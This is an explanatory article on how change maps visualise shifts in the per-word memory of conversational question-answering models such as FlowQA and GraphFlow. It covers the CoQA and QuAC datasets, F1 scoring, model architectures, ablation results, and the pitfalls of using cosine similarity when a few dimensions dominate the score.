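# Visualising which memory regions of a conversational question-answering model change across dialogue turns

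## Answering a series of questions about one passage

A change map is a copy of a text passage that highlights the words whose stored representation in a question-answering model changed most between one question and the next. Researchers use these maps to see which part of the passage the model's memory responds to when the conversation changes subject. *FLOWQA* (Huang, Choi and Yih, 2018) introduced the technique for a reading model of the same name, and *GraphFlow* (Chen, Wu and Zaki, 2019) reused it for its own model.

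Both models perform conversational machine comprehension, also called conversational question answering. Gupta, Rawat and Yu (2020), in *Conversational Machine Comprehension*, define the task as producing the answer $A_i$ to a new question $Q_i$, given a passage $P$ and the questions and answers so far, $Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1}$. One question and its answer make a turn. The passage stays the same for the whole dialogue, while the history grows with each turn. Zaib, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Conversational Question Answering*, describe the task as a simplified form of conversational search, in which the system returns one answer instead of a list of documents.

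The model needs the conversation history because people leave out of a question whatever the other person already knows. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018), in *CoQA*, use the example of a news passage about the 2013 race for governor of Virginia. The questioner asks what the candidates are running for, hears "Governor", and then asks only "Where?" Without the earlier turns, the answer could be Virginia or Richmond, where the loser is expected to concede. A few turns later, "his" refers to the Democrat, Terry McAuliffe, and in the next question "he" refers to the Republican, Ken Cuccinelli. In a sample of 150 questions, Reddy and colleagues found that about half contained a pronoun or similar word referring back to the conversation. Another fifth depended on the history without any such marker, as "Where?" does, and only 30.5% made sense alone.

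### The two datasets

Nearly all work on this task from 2018 to 2020 is based on two collections of human dialogues, CoQA and QuAC, both released in August 2018.

For CoQA, Reddy and colleagues paired crowd workers who could both see the passage. One asked questions, and the software prompted that worker to rephrase if they typed a word that appeared in the passage. The other highlighted the text that supported the answer and then edited it into a natural reply. The passages come from seven kinds of source, including children's stories, news and school English exams. Reddy and colleagues picked passages with several characters and events, because a passage about a single entity tends to produce questions only about that entity. That choice matters for change maps, which need a conversation that moves between subjects.

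In *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), the conversation is more lopsided. A "student" sees only the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article and the heading of one of its sections, and tries to learn what the section contains. A "teacher" sees the section and may reply only by selecting an excerpt of at most 30 words or punctuation marks and signalling whether the subject is worth pursuing. In one dialogue the student asks about the origin of Daffy Duck, learns that the character first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*, and then asks, "What was he like in that episode?" Students who cannot see the text ask vaguer questions, and the section has no answer to about one question in five.

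| | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 127,000 | 98,000 |
| Conversations | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Average turns per conversation | 15.2 | 7.2 |
| Questioner sees the passage | yes | no |
| Average passage length, in words | 271 | 401 |
| Average question length, in words | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Average answer length, in words | 2.7 | 14.6 |

### Scoring an answer

Both datasets use a score called F1, which measures how far the words of a model's answer overlap with the words of a human one. It goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier collection of stand-alone questions about Wikipedia passages. The scorer strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", ignores word order, and counts the words that the two answers share. Precision $P$ is the shared share of the model's words, recall $R$ is the shared share of the human's words, and

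$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the question is "Who is the Democratic candidate?", the human answer is "Terry McAuliffe", and the model replies "the Democrat Terry McAuliffe". Scoring ignores "the", so the model's answer has three words, two of which match, and $P = 2/3$. Both words of the human answer appear in the reply, so $R = 1$. F1 is therefore 0.8, which papers usually report as 80. A reply of "Ken Cuccinelli" would score 0.

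Test questions have several human answers, and the scorer keeps the best match. This reduces the metric's main fault, which is that it marks down correct answers that are worded differently, but doesn't remove it. Asked whether Jenny liked her new room, one person answered "yes" and another "she loved it". Both answers are right, but they have no words in common. When researchers score people's answers against one another, people therefore get only 88.8 out of 100 on CoQA and about 81 on QuAC.

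To measure how much the history matters, Reddy and colleagues asked people to answer 300 CoQA questions of one or two words, showing them varying amounts of the preceding conversation. People scored an F1 of 19.9 with no history, 79.8 with the single preceding turn, 85.3 with two turns, and 86.4 with the full conversation. Very short questions are the most likely to depend on context, so the drop without history would be smaller across the whole dataset. Still, most of the context people need to understand a short follow-up is evidently in the last turn or two.

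### When the topic shifts

A topic shift occurs when the dialogue moves from one event or subject in the passage to another. In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) labelled the questions on 50 passages from each dataset and counted 21.6% of CoQA's as topic shifts, against 35.4% of QuAC's. Most of the rest "drill down", asking for more about the subject already under discussion (72.0% of all questions in CoQA and 55.3% in QuAC). Returns to an abandoned subject are rare in both. One person assigned these labels, and the definition of a topic shift is a little unclear. Yatskar defines it as a question about "something previously discussed", while Gupta and colleagues restate it as a question not immediately relevant to what came before, which fits the name better. Gupta and colleagues also write that CoQA lacks topic shifts, which seems inconsistent with Yatskar's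 count of about one question in five.

Questions also tend to move through the passage from beginning to end. Reddy and colleagues divided each CoQA passage into ten equal chunks and found that early turns concentrate on the first chunks and later turns on the later ones, with the focus usually staying in the same chunk or moving to a neighbouring one. Choi and colleagues saw the same pattern in QuAC, even though the student asking the questions cannot see the text. Much of this movement can be predicted from the location of the previous answer. A simple baseline they built, which uses only that location and ignores the words of the question, scored 31.5 F1, twice the score of picking a random sentence.

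Choi and colleagues compared two versions of a reading model called BiDAF++, one that received information about earlier turns and one that did not. Both became less accurate as the distance in the passage between one answer and the next grew. Agreement among people also fell, but much less. The version with information about earlier turns handled small shifts better.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a CoQA passage about a man who travels to be with his dying father, stays on alone in the father's apartment, and takes in a stray cat that he names Willis. Five years later, people tell him it was nice of him to rescue the cat, but he thinks that he and the cat rescued each other. In the simplified version that opens their account of the model, the question "What did he feel?" comes up at different points in the conversation, and its wording alone doesn't determine the answer.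 The right answer is "lonely" when the conversation is about the father's death, but changes to the man and cat having saved each other once the conversation has moved on five years.

In the actual dialogue the early question is more explicit: "How did he feel after his dad died?" Both FlowQA and BiDAF++ answered "lonely". Both also answered correctly when the questioner changed the subject and asked what people had said to the man about Willis. They differed on the follow-ups. When asked "What did he feel?", BiDAF++ answered "lonely" again, while FlowQA answered "rescued each other". Huang and colleagues suggest that BiDAF++ had missed the shift and was still answering about the father's death, which takes up most of the passage. They offer this as speculation, and one hand-picked dialogue can't support more. But it does show why someone would want to look inside the models, since two models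 can agree on the question that changes the subject and still differ in what they carry forward from it.

The reading models in this line of work date from 2018 to 2020, and their scores are of historical interest only. General language models now do the same job, taking the passage and the whole conversation as a single text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for such models, presents a QuAC dialogue this way, giving the article's title and background, the section, at least two earlier questions with their answers, and then the new question followed by a blank. *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses QuAC to test language models, with the same F1 measure.

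### States, layers, recurrent units and attention

Four terms from machine learning are necessary for understanding what a change map compares.

A *state* is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model holds for one word. The vector usually starts as a fixed entry in a lookup table, where words with similar meanings have similar entries. The model then adjusts it to fit the surrounding words. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (Gao, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "bank", which has one vector when it appears near a river and a different one in the name of a company. The question can also change the vector, so "lonely" in the passage about Willis may have one state when the question concerns the father's death and another when it concerns the cat. No single number has an obvious meaning, so people compare whole states rather than try to read them.

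A *layer* is one stage of the computation. It takes in a vector for every word and outputs a new one, which the next layer takes as input. Reading models stack several layers, so each word has one state per layer, and the model computes a new set of states at every turn. Identifying a particular state therefore requires the word, the layer and the turn.

A *recurrent unit* goes through a sequence one step at a time and carries a state along with it. At each step it combines the old state with the new input. The version that matters here is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, from *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). At step $t$ it computes a proposed new state $\tilde{h}_t$ from the input and the old state $h_{t-1}$, and then blends the two:

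$$h_t = z\,h_{t-1} + (1-z)\,\tilde{h}_t.$$

The update gate $z$ lies between 0 and 1, and the unit computes it at each step for each number in the state. If the old value is 0.8 and the proposed new value is 0.2, a gate of 0.9 gives 0.74, which is close to the old value, while a gate of 0.1 gives 0.26, which is close to the new one. A separate reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the proposal. In most uses the steps are the successive words of a text. FlowQA also runs recurrent units whose steps are the turns of the dialogue, which gives each passage word a memory of earlier questions.

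*Attention* lets a model bring information from many words into the vector for one word, in the form of a weighted mixture. Gao and colleagues set it out in three steps for a passage word and the words of a question. The model computes a relevance score $s_i$ for each question word $i$. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)},$$

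and it adds up the question words' vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For the passage word "lonely" and the question "What did he feel?", the weights might be 0.1 for "what", 0.05 for "did", 0.15 for "he" and 0.7 for "feel". The mixture would then consist mostly of the vector for "feel".

An attention map shows these weights, which describe how a model combines information within a single computation, whereas a change map compares two finished states of the same word, one turn apart. Both maps highlight words in a text, so they are easy to confuse, and Huang and colleagues warn beside their own maps that "this is *not attention*".

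## How a reading model stores one state for each passage word

The states that a change map compares form a table of numbers with one row for each word of the passage. Huang and colleagues describe FlowQA's memory as an $m \times d$ matrix, where $m$ is the number of words in the passage and $d$ is the number of values in each word's state. FlowQA uses $d = 125$, so an average CoQA passage of 271 words takes 33,875 numbers. The model updates the whole table once per turn:

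$$M_i = \text{update}(M_{i-1}, P, Q_i),$$

where $M_i$ is the memory after question $i$ and $P$ is the passage. Because the passage never changes, row 40 belongs to the same word at every turn, and a researcher can compare the row with its own earlier version (the usual measure is cosine similarity, which tells how closely two vectors point in the same direction). A word that occurs twice in the passage has two rows. A memory region is simply a group of rows, such as those for one sentence.

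### Pasting, marking and carrying states forward

Most earlier models for CoQA and QuAC had no such memory. Their designers supplied the conversation history as part of the input instead, and the easiest way to do that is to paste the old questions and answers in front of the new question. *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019) defines the combined question at turn $k$ as

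$$Q_k^* = \{Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_{k-1}, A_{k-1}, Q_k\},$$

with a tag before each question and each answer. The model then treats $Q_k^*$ as one long question. In a long dialogue the pasted text eventually exceeds what the model can take in, and some of it has to go. Gao and colleagues put the limit at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for many readers built on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018.

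Pasting also brought limited gains. Reddy and colleagues found that including turns before the most recent one did not improve their CoQA baselines, and Choi and colleagues saw no gain on QuAC when they first tried pasting in old questions.

Choi and colleagues therefore marked old answers in the passage. Their version of BiDAF++ adds a marker vector to the input of every passage word that belonged to one of the last few answers. In the published code, which AllenNLP's *dialog qa* documents, the marker is ten numbers long by default. On QuAC's test questions, the model scored 50.2 F1 with no history, 59.0 with one marked answer, 60.1 with two and 59.5 with three, so nearly all of the gain came with the first marked answer.

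Pasting and marking change only a model's input. At each turn, the model still computes a state for every passage word, picks an answer and discards the states. Huang and colleagues proposed keeping them, reasoning that the states computed for an earlier question may capture related phrases and facts in the passage as well as the answer, and that these are clues to what the conversation is about. They call the mechanism for passing states between turns "flow". FlowQA combines flow with marking, and GraphFlow combines it with both marking and pasting.

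### What differs in a word's input from turn to turn

Each passage word enters FlowQA as one long vector. Most of that vector is the same at every turn because it consists of pretrained word vectors that depend only on the passage, but three parts can differ between turns.

One is a single bit, which is 1 if the word occurs in the current question and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the question about the man and his cat changes from "How did he feel after his dad died?" to "What did people say to him about Willis?" The bit changes to 1 for every "Willis" in the passage, but also for every "to", whatever the sentence is about.

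Another part of the input is the attended question vector, an average of the question's word vectors weighted by attention. Question words that resemble the passage word get more weight, which lets the model connect related but different words, such as "car" and "vehicle". Because the weights add up to 1, every passage word receives some mixture of the current question's word vectors, even if the word is unrelated to the question. A new question will therefore normally change this part of the input across the entire passage.

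The last part, which is optional, marks the words that belonged to the previous answer or the previous $N$ answers, so the marked words change as the conversation goes on.

FlowQA takes the bit and the attended question vector from DrQA, the single-question reading model in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017). DrQA scored 78.8 F1 on SQuAD's development questions. Removing either input lowered the score by 1.5 points, while removing both lowered it by 19.4, so either one can apparently make up for most of the loss of the other. With both removed, DrQA computes its passage states without any information about the question and uses the question only when it picks the answer. FlowQA depends less on these two inputs because it uses the question again in a higher layer.

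### The Integration-Flow layer

FlowQA's memory is inside a component that Huang and colleagues call the Integration-Flow layer. It works in two steps and then joins the results.

In the integration step, a two-way recurrent network goes through the passage once for each question:

$$\hat{c}_{i,1}, \ldots, \hat{c}_{i,m} = \text{BiLSTM}(c_{i,1}, \ldots, c_{i,m}).$$

Here $c_{i,j}$ is the vector for word $j$ at turn $i$. An LSTM is a recurrent unit similar to a GRU, and a BiLSTM is a pair of LSTMs, one running forwards through the words and the other backwards. Each LSTM produces 125 numbers per word, so $\hat{c}_{i,j}$ has 250 numbers that reflect the text on both sides of the word.

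In the flow step, a GRU runs across the turns, separately for each word:

$$f_{1,j}, \ldots, f_{t,j} = \text{GRU}(\hat{c}_{1,j}, \ldots, \hat{c}_{t,j}).$$

At turn $i$, a trained GRU combines the new vector $\hat{c}_{i,j}$ with the word's old state $f_{i-1,j}$ to produce its new state $f_{i,j}$. The same GRU updates every word's state, but no information passes between words during this step. The GRU runs only forwards through the turns, because question $i+1$ isn't available when the model answers question $i$. The states $f_{i,1}, \ldots, f_{i,m}$ are the rows of the memory $M_i$.

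Finally, the layer joins the two outputs end to end,

$$c'_{i,j} = [\hat{c}_{i,j};\, f_{i,j}],$$

which gives 375 numbers per word for the next layer to use. The first 250 come from the passage as read for the current question, and the last 125 from the memory.

The table shows how a state develops by tracking one of the 125 values in the memory for "lonely", in the sentence "I was lonely", across three questions treated here as consecutive. The bit and the answer mark follow from the dialogue, but the proposed values and gates are invented for illustration. As in the GRU formula given earlier, the new value is $z$ times the old value plus $1-z$ times the proposed one.

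| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How did he feel after his dad died? | What did people say to him about Willis? | What did he feel? |
| Word occurs in the question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word belongs to the previous answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Old value | 0 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Proposed value | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gate $z$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| New value | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The value drops by 0.31 when the subject changes from the father's death to the cat, and then barely changes. If the other 124 values behaved the same way, a change map would highlight "lonely" between turns 1 and 2 but not between turns 2 and 3. The answer mark also switches on at turn 2 and off at turn 3, which could alter the state even if the questions were unrelated to the word.

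When FlowQA runs without answer marks, the BiLSTM in the lowest layer receives only the passage and the current question. It therefore produces the same vector for "lonely" whether "What did he feel?" is the first question or the fifteenth, and only the GRU's contribution differs. The BiLSTM one layer up receives the joined vectors of all the words, so history stored at one word can reach the others. The state of "lonely" may change because of something stored at "rescue", in the next paragraph of the passage.

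### Why the layer alternates between passage and turns

The Integration-Flow layer reads the passage for all the questions at once, then runs across the turns for all the words at once. With CoQA's averages of 271 words and 15.2 turns, this takes about 286 steps in a row. A more obvious design would finish reading the passage for one question before passing the resulting states to the next turn. This would be slower, with about 4,100 steps in a row for a single layer, because each step in a recurrent network has to wait for the one before it.

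Huang and colleagues found that alternating made one pass through the training data 8.1 times faster on CoQA and 4.2 times faster on QuAC, where the dialogues are shorter. These speedups are smaller than the roughly 14 and 7 times expected from the step counts alone because other parts of the computation take the same time either way. The saving applies to training, when the whole dialogue is available. In live use, questions arrive one at a time, so the model cannot read them in parallel.

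FlowQA has three Integration-Flow layers, each with its own memory. The first two are directly above the word inputs. The model then attends to the question again, using the lower layers' states as well as the word vectors, and passes the result to the third Integration-Flow layer. Next, each passage word attends to the rest of the passage, and a final BiLSTM, which has no flow, produces the output that the model uses to choose the first and last words of the answer. The three memories can therefore affect this choice only indirectly, after at least one more round of mixing between words.

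FlowQA also has a separate, much smaller memory for the questions. It condenses each question into one vector and runs an LSTM over those vectors, turn by turn. This memory has no rows for passage words, so it doesn't appear in a change map.

### Removing the memory from FlowQA

Huang and colleagues measured how much each part of FlowQA contributes by training versions without that part and comparing their F1 scores on the development questions of both datasets.

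| Version of FlowQA | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Previous answer marked | 76.2 | 64.2 |
| Same, without flow | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| Same, without question memory | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Same, without either | 71.5 | 61.4 |
| No answers marked | 75.0 | 59.0 |
| Two previous answers marked | 76.0 | 64.6 |
| All previous answers marked | 75.3 | 64.6 |

Removing the flow lowers the score by 3.7 points on CoQA and 2.1 on QuAC. If the question memory has already been removed, the drops are slightly larger, at 4.6 and 2.7. Huang and colleagues report a 4.1-point drop on CoQA, which is close to the average of 3.7 and 4.6. With neither memory, FlowQA scores only about one point higher than BiDAF++ with marked answers, so most of its advantage over that model seems to come from the flow.

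They used one fixed random seed, so it is unclear how much of any difference is due to chance. In *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*, Chiang, Ye and Chen (2019) trained FlowQA with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.22 points on CoQA and 0.30 on QuAC. The losses from removing the flow are many times larger than these deviations, but the 0.1-point loss from removing the question memory alone is smaller than either and could easily be noise.

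Flow and answer marks can partly replace each other, and which matters more depends on the dataset. On CoQA, the model scores 75.0 with flow but no marks, and 72.5 with marks but no flow. On QuAC, it scores 59.0 with flow but no marks, and 62.1 with marks but no flow. Huang and colleagues suggest that QuAC's open-ended questions often have several valid answers, so a follow-up depends on which one the teacher chose. This seems plausible, because without marks the memory holds only what the model computed for each question and does not record the teacher's answer.

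Huang and colleagues also tested removing the flow on SCONE, a dataset in which a model follows a series of instructions about a small artificial world. They encoded the world's current condition as the passage, the instruction as the question and the resulting change as the answer. In one domain, people in coloured shirts and hats enter, leave and trade hats. Removing the flow there lowered accuracy after five instructions from 74.5% to 58.2%. In another domain, where the instructions concern beakers of coloured liquid, accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 74.1%. The model received the earlier instructions as pasted text in both cases, so these losses measure what the flow adds beyond that text.

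### GraphFlow's graph and gate

Chen and colleagues object that FlowQA works in an unnatural order. Its layer reads the passage separately for each question and then brings in the results of earlier turns, whereas people, they argue, start a new question from where the last one left them. How people read is weak evidence about which network will work best, but the objection does point to a real difference between FlowQA and GraphFlow. In FlowQA, passage words can exchange information from earlier turns' states only in the next layer up, while in GraphFlow they can do so within the same layer.

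It starts by building a graph, a network of links between passage words. The model scores every pair of words by

$$A_i = \text{ReLU}(U W_i)^\top\, \text{ReLU}(U W_i),$$

where $W_i$ holds the words' input vectors at turn $i$, $U$ is a matrix learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each word keeps its ten strongest links, counting the one to itself, and the model turns their scores into weights that add up to 1. Since the input vectors contain information about the question and the history, GraphFlow has to rebuild the graph at every turn. "Willis" might be linked to "rescue" for one question and to "father's" for another.

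A BiLSTM then reads the passage, and a gate fuses each word's new state $a$ with its finished state $b$ from the previous turn:

$$\text{Fuse}(a, b) = z * a + (1 - z) * b, \qquad z = \sigma(W_z[a;\, b;\, a * b;\, a - b] + \beta).$$

The star denotes element-by-element multiplication, $W_z$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. A high $z$ gives more weight to the new state, the opposite of the gate in a GRU. If the new value is 0.2 and the old one is 0.8, a gate of 0.9 gives 0.26. At the first turn there is no old state, so the model skips the fusion.

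A graph neural network starts from the fused states and repeatedly updates each word's state from a weighted sum of its neighbours' states. Chen and colleagues used five rounds of updates for CoQA and three for QuAC. The result is the memory for that turn, with 300 numbers per word, which the model passes to the next turn's gate. GraphFlow stacks two of these layers and attends to the question again between them. A turn can't begin its graph step until the previous turn has finished, so GraphFlow can't use FlowQA's training shortcut.

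GraphFlow scored 77.3 on CoQA's test questions, compared with 75.0 for FlowQA, and 64.9 on QuAC, compared with 64.1. GraphFlow also uses word vectors from BERT, which FlowQA doesn't, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the two models' different memories.

The removal tests are more direct, but their published numbers conflict. In the final version of the GraphFlow paper, from 2020, cutting the link between turns in a model without BERT vectors lowers F1 on CoQA's development questions by 6.1 points, from 76.0 to 69.9. The full model scores 78.3. In the 2019 workshop version, Chen and colleagues report the same 69.9 without the link, but give the model without BERT only 70.2, and credit the link with 0.3 points and the graph with 1.1. The two estimates of the link's effect differ only because the baseline scores differ. A loss of 0.3 would be about the size of the variation Chiang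 and colleagues saw between training runs of FlowQA. The later figure is presumably the corrected one, but FlowQA's results are firmer evidence that this kind of memory helps.

Removing other parts of GraphFlow shows how much its records of the history overlap. Without pasted turns or marked answers, the otherwise complete model still scores 76.7, a loss of only 1.6 points. Removing just the marks lowers the score to 76.6, and removing just the pasted questions lowers it to 78.2. Chen and colleagues suspect that the marks help because consecutive answers tend to be close together in the passage.

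### What a removal can prove

The FlowQA results support the claim that the memory as a whole improves the answers. The effect appears on two datasets, with and without the question memory, and is well beyond the variation between training runs. However, removing the flow also makes the model smaller, since each word's vector shrinks from 375 numbers to 250 in every Integration-Flow layer, and this could explain some of the drop in performance. A stricter test would keep the GRU but reset its state to zero at every turn, so that the model had the same size but no history. Cutting GraphFlow's link between turns comes closer to this test because the graph network stays in place, but GraphFlow's baseline is uncertain.

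Neither experiment shows which region of the memory helps, because both remove the history from every row at once and report an average over thousands of questions. FlowQA would lose the same 3.7 points whether every row contributed a little or only the rows for the previous answer mattered and the other 260 or so were useless. A change map, by contrast, marks particular words at one turn. To test whether those words matter, a researcher would have to overwrite their rows in a trained model while leaving the rest of the memory intact, and check whether the answer changes.

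## How the change in each word's state is measured and drawn

Making a change map requires no extra training. It needs only the states from two consecutive turns, which the model computes anyway. Huang and colleagues describe the method in one sentence. Written out as an algorithm, it has four steps:

1. Run the trained model through the dialogue as far as turn $i$.
2. Save the state of every passage word $j$ at turn $i-1$ and at turn $i$, both from the same layer.
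3. For each word, compute the cosine similarity $s_{i,j}$ of its two states.
4. Print the passage and highlight the words with the lowest similarity.

A dialogue of 15 questions yields 14 maps, because the first question has nothing before it to compare with.

Two settings in the first step can alter a map. One is dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. Huang and colleagues trained FlowQA with a dropout rate of 0.4. If dropout stays on, the same question gives different states each time, so the map maker has to switch it off. The other setting is which answers to earlier questions are marked. Huang and colleagues mark the human answers. Using the model's own answers instead would mark different words whenever the model was wrong, and the states of those words might change.

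### What cosine similarity measures

For two states $u$ and $v$, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \|u\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k u_k^2}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two states number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 if the states point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The table shows the score for three words with invented states of two numbers each, along with the Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between the two states.

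| Word | State at turn $i-1$ | State at turn $i$ | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| girl | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| with | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| camp | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 2 |

The state of "camp" has doubled in length, but its cosine similarity is 1, the same as for a word that hasn't changed. A map of the two most changed words would highlight "with" and "girl" if change is measured by cosine similarity, and "with" and "camp" if it is measured by distance.

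Whether that is a fault depends on what the model stores in the length. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) recommends cosine when the pattern of the numbers matters more than their overall scale, but warns against it when length carries something important, such as confidence. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) describes a version of the search model E5 trained without the step that gives all vectors the same length. That version scored 0.944 out of 1 when it ranked documents by a product that takes length into account, but 0.227 when it ranked them by cosine. FlowQA does not rescale a word's memory before passing it to the next layer, so a change in length reaches the rest of the model.

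The argument for cosine over distance is that distance depends on the typical length of a state, which can differ greatly between layers. *PDTrim* (2025) reports that the average length in the language model Qwen2.5-7B grows from 14 in the lowest layer to 620 in the highest, so a distance of 10 would be a huge change in the lowest layer but trivial in the highest.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compared the two measures by tracking how much a language model's state changes from one generated token to the next. They tested whether the average change separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, using AUROC, the chance that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems, distance scored 0.82 and cosine 0.16, and they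 conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement rather than its direction. But cosine similarity falls as change rises, and they appear to have scored it without reversing it. Reversing it would turn 0.16 into 0.84, slightly better than distance. On a harder set of problems, the reversed figure would be 0.64, against 0.67 for distance, so the two measures look about equally good. This possible scoring error is a good reason to plot $d_{i,j} = 1 - s_{i,j}$, which rises with change, and to label it clearly.

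### When a few numbers dominate the score

Cosine similarity can also miss a change of direction. Suppose a word's state goes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The last two numbers have swapped, and on their own they would give a score of 0. The full score is still 100/101, or about 0.99, because the entire numerator comes from the unchanged 10.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how common this is in language models. Since the numerator is a sum, they could calculate the share that each dimension (each position in the vector) contributes to the score:

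$$\frac{u_k v_k}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

They averaged each dimension's share of the score over 500,000 random pairs of words from Wikipedia, in four models whose states have 768 dimensions. In the later layers of every model, one to five dimensions dominated the score. The extreme case was XLNet, where a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average score in two layers. Removing one dimension from BERT's layer 11 changed the scores so much that the new ones explained only 4.6% of the variation in the old.

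What a dominant dimension does to a change map depends on whether it varies. If it keeps a large constant value $C$, and $a$ and $b$ are the remaining parts of the two states, then

$$\cos(u,v) \approx 1 - \frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2C^2}.$$

All scores fall in a narrow band just below 1, where their order depends on Euclidean distance instead of angle. For example, a word that goes from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 4, 0) scores 0.983, lower than the 0.990 above, although without the constant 10 its vector has only doubled in length and still points the same way. A map of the lowest-scoring words would still show large changes, but a map with a fixed threshold of 0.9 would be blank. If the dominant dimension varies between turns, it largely determines which words the map highlights.

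Timkey and van Schijndel found that dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. A change map compares a word with itself in the same position, so these influences should mostly stay constant.

The problem persists in some recent models but not in others. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied how six models represent negation. For each language, they subtracted the average state for affirmative sentences from the average for negated ones, then compared the resulting vectors across languages. In the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, one dimension was more than 2,000 times the size of the median one. Setting it to zero lowered the average cosine similarity from about 0.96 to between 0.64 and 0.67. In the 1-billion-parameter version, doing the same raised the similarity from 0.54 to 0.64,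 because the large dimension differed between languages. In the Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest dimension made almost no difference. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that the largest raw values also varied between models, reaching around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

Some of these extreme values, called massive activations, occur at only a few tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the state of such a token points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. A cosine map would therefore show that token as unchanged even if all the small numbers in its state had been replaced. Training with a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) can apparently avoid these outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way without them.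 Changing the architecture may not be enough. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the outliers formed again inside it.

None of these studies covers FlowQA or GraphFlow. The gated recurrent unit in FlowQA keeps every value in a state between −1 and 1, so none can reach the thousands. This limits the problem, but one dimension can still dominate the cosine similarity if its value is much larger than the others. For example, a change from (1, 0.1, 0) to (1, 0, 0.1) also scores 0.99. Anyone making a map can check for this by calculating the largest share of the similarity that any one dimension contributes.

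### Correcting for dominant dimensions

Several corrections exist, and they give different results. The table shows three of them applied to the change from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1).

| Correction | States after correction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 |
| Set the dominant dimension to zero | (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Replace values by their ranks | (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) | 0.5 |
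| Standardise each dimension | (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The score for ranks is Spearman's correlation, which is the cosine similarity of the ranks after subtracting their average. Standardising subtracts a dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated from a large sample of states. The example assumes that the three dimensions have averages of 10, 0.5 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

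Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether each correction made the similarity of two words' states agree better with human ratings of the words' similarity. Standardising worked best, and helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Using ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising, and needs no sample. Subtracting the average alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary a lot. A milder option is to cap the five most variable dimensions at three standard deviations from their average, as *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) does for a different statistic.

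Standardising seems the best default for a change map, but it also moves the point from which cosine measures direction. If the average state were (3, 0), subtracting it would change the states of "camp" to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the word would go from the least changed in the example to the most changed.

These corrections should be applied to the measurement and not to the model, because a map of an altered model would not describe the original. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found between 4 and 38 dimensions with consistently extreme values in the last layer of eight language models. Setting them to zero while the model was running lowered next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though it made almost no difference in two other models.

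### Choices a map maker has to state

The text of FlowQA's appendix doesn't specify which of the model's three memory layers the states come from. The choice could matter because only the third layer follows the model's second round of attention to the question, so it may respond more to the question's wording. Huang and colleagues refer to the "memory vector", which presumably means the 125 numbers from the recurrent unit, not the 375 that the layer passes upwards. Chen and colleagues don't specify which of GraphFlow's two layers they used either. Publishing a map for each layer is safest, since an average could hide differences between them.

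Neither paper gives a cut-off for highlighting. A fixed threshold is useful because the number of highlighted words can rise and fall with the amount of change, but a threshold that suits one model may be meaningless in another. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the final states that models produce for different prompts and found an average cosine similarity of around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral, against around 0.8 in Pythia. A similarity threshold of 0.5 would count most of those pairs as different in Llama and Mistral, but few in Pythia.

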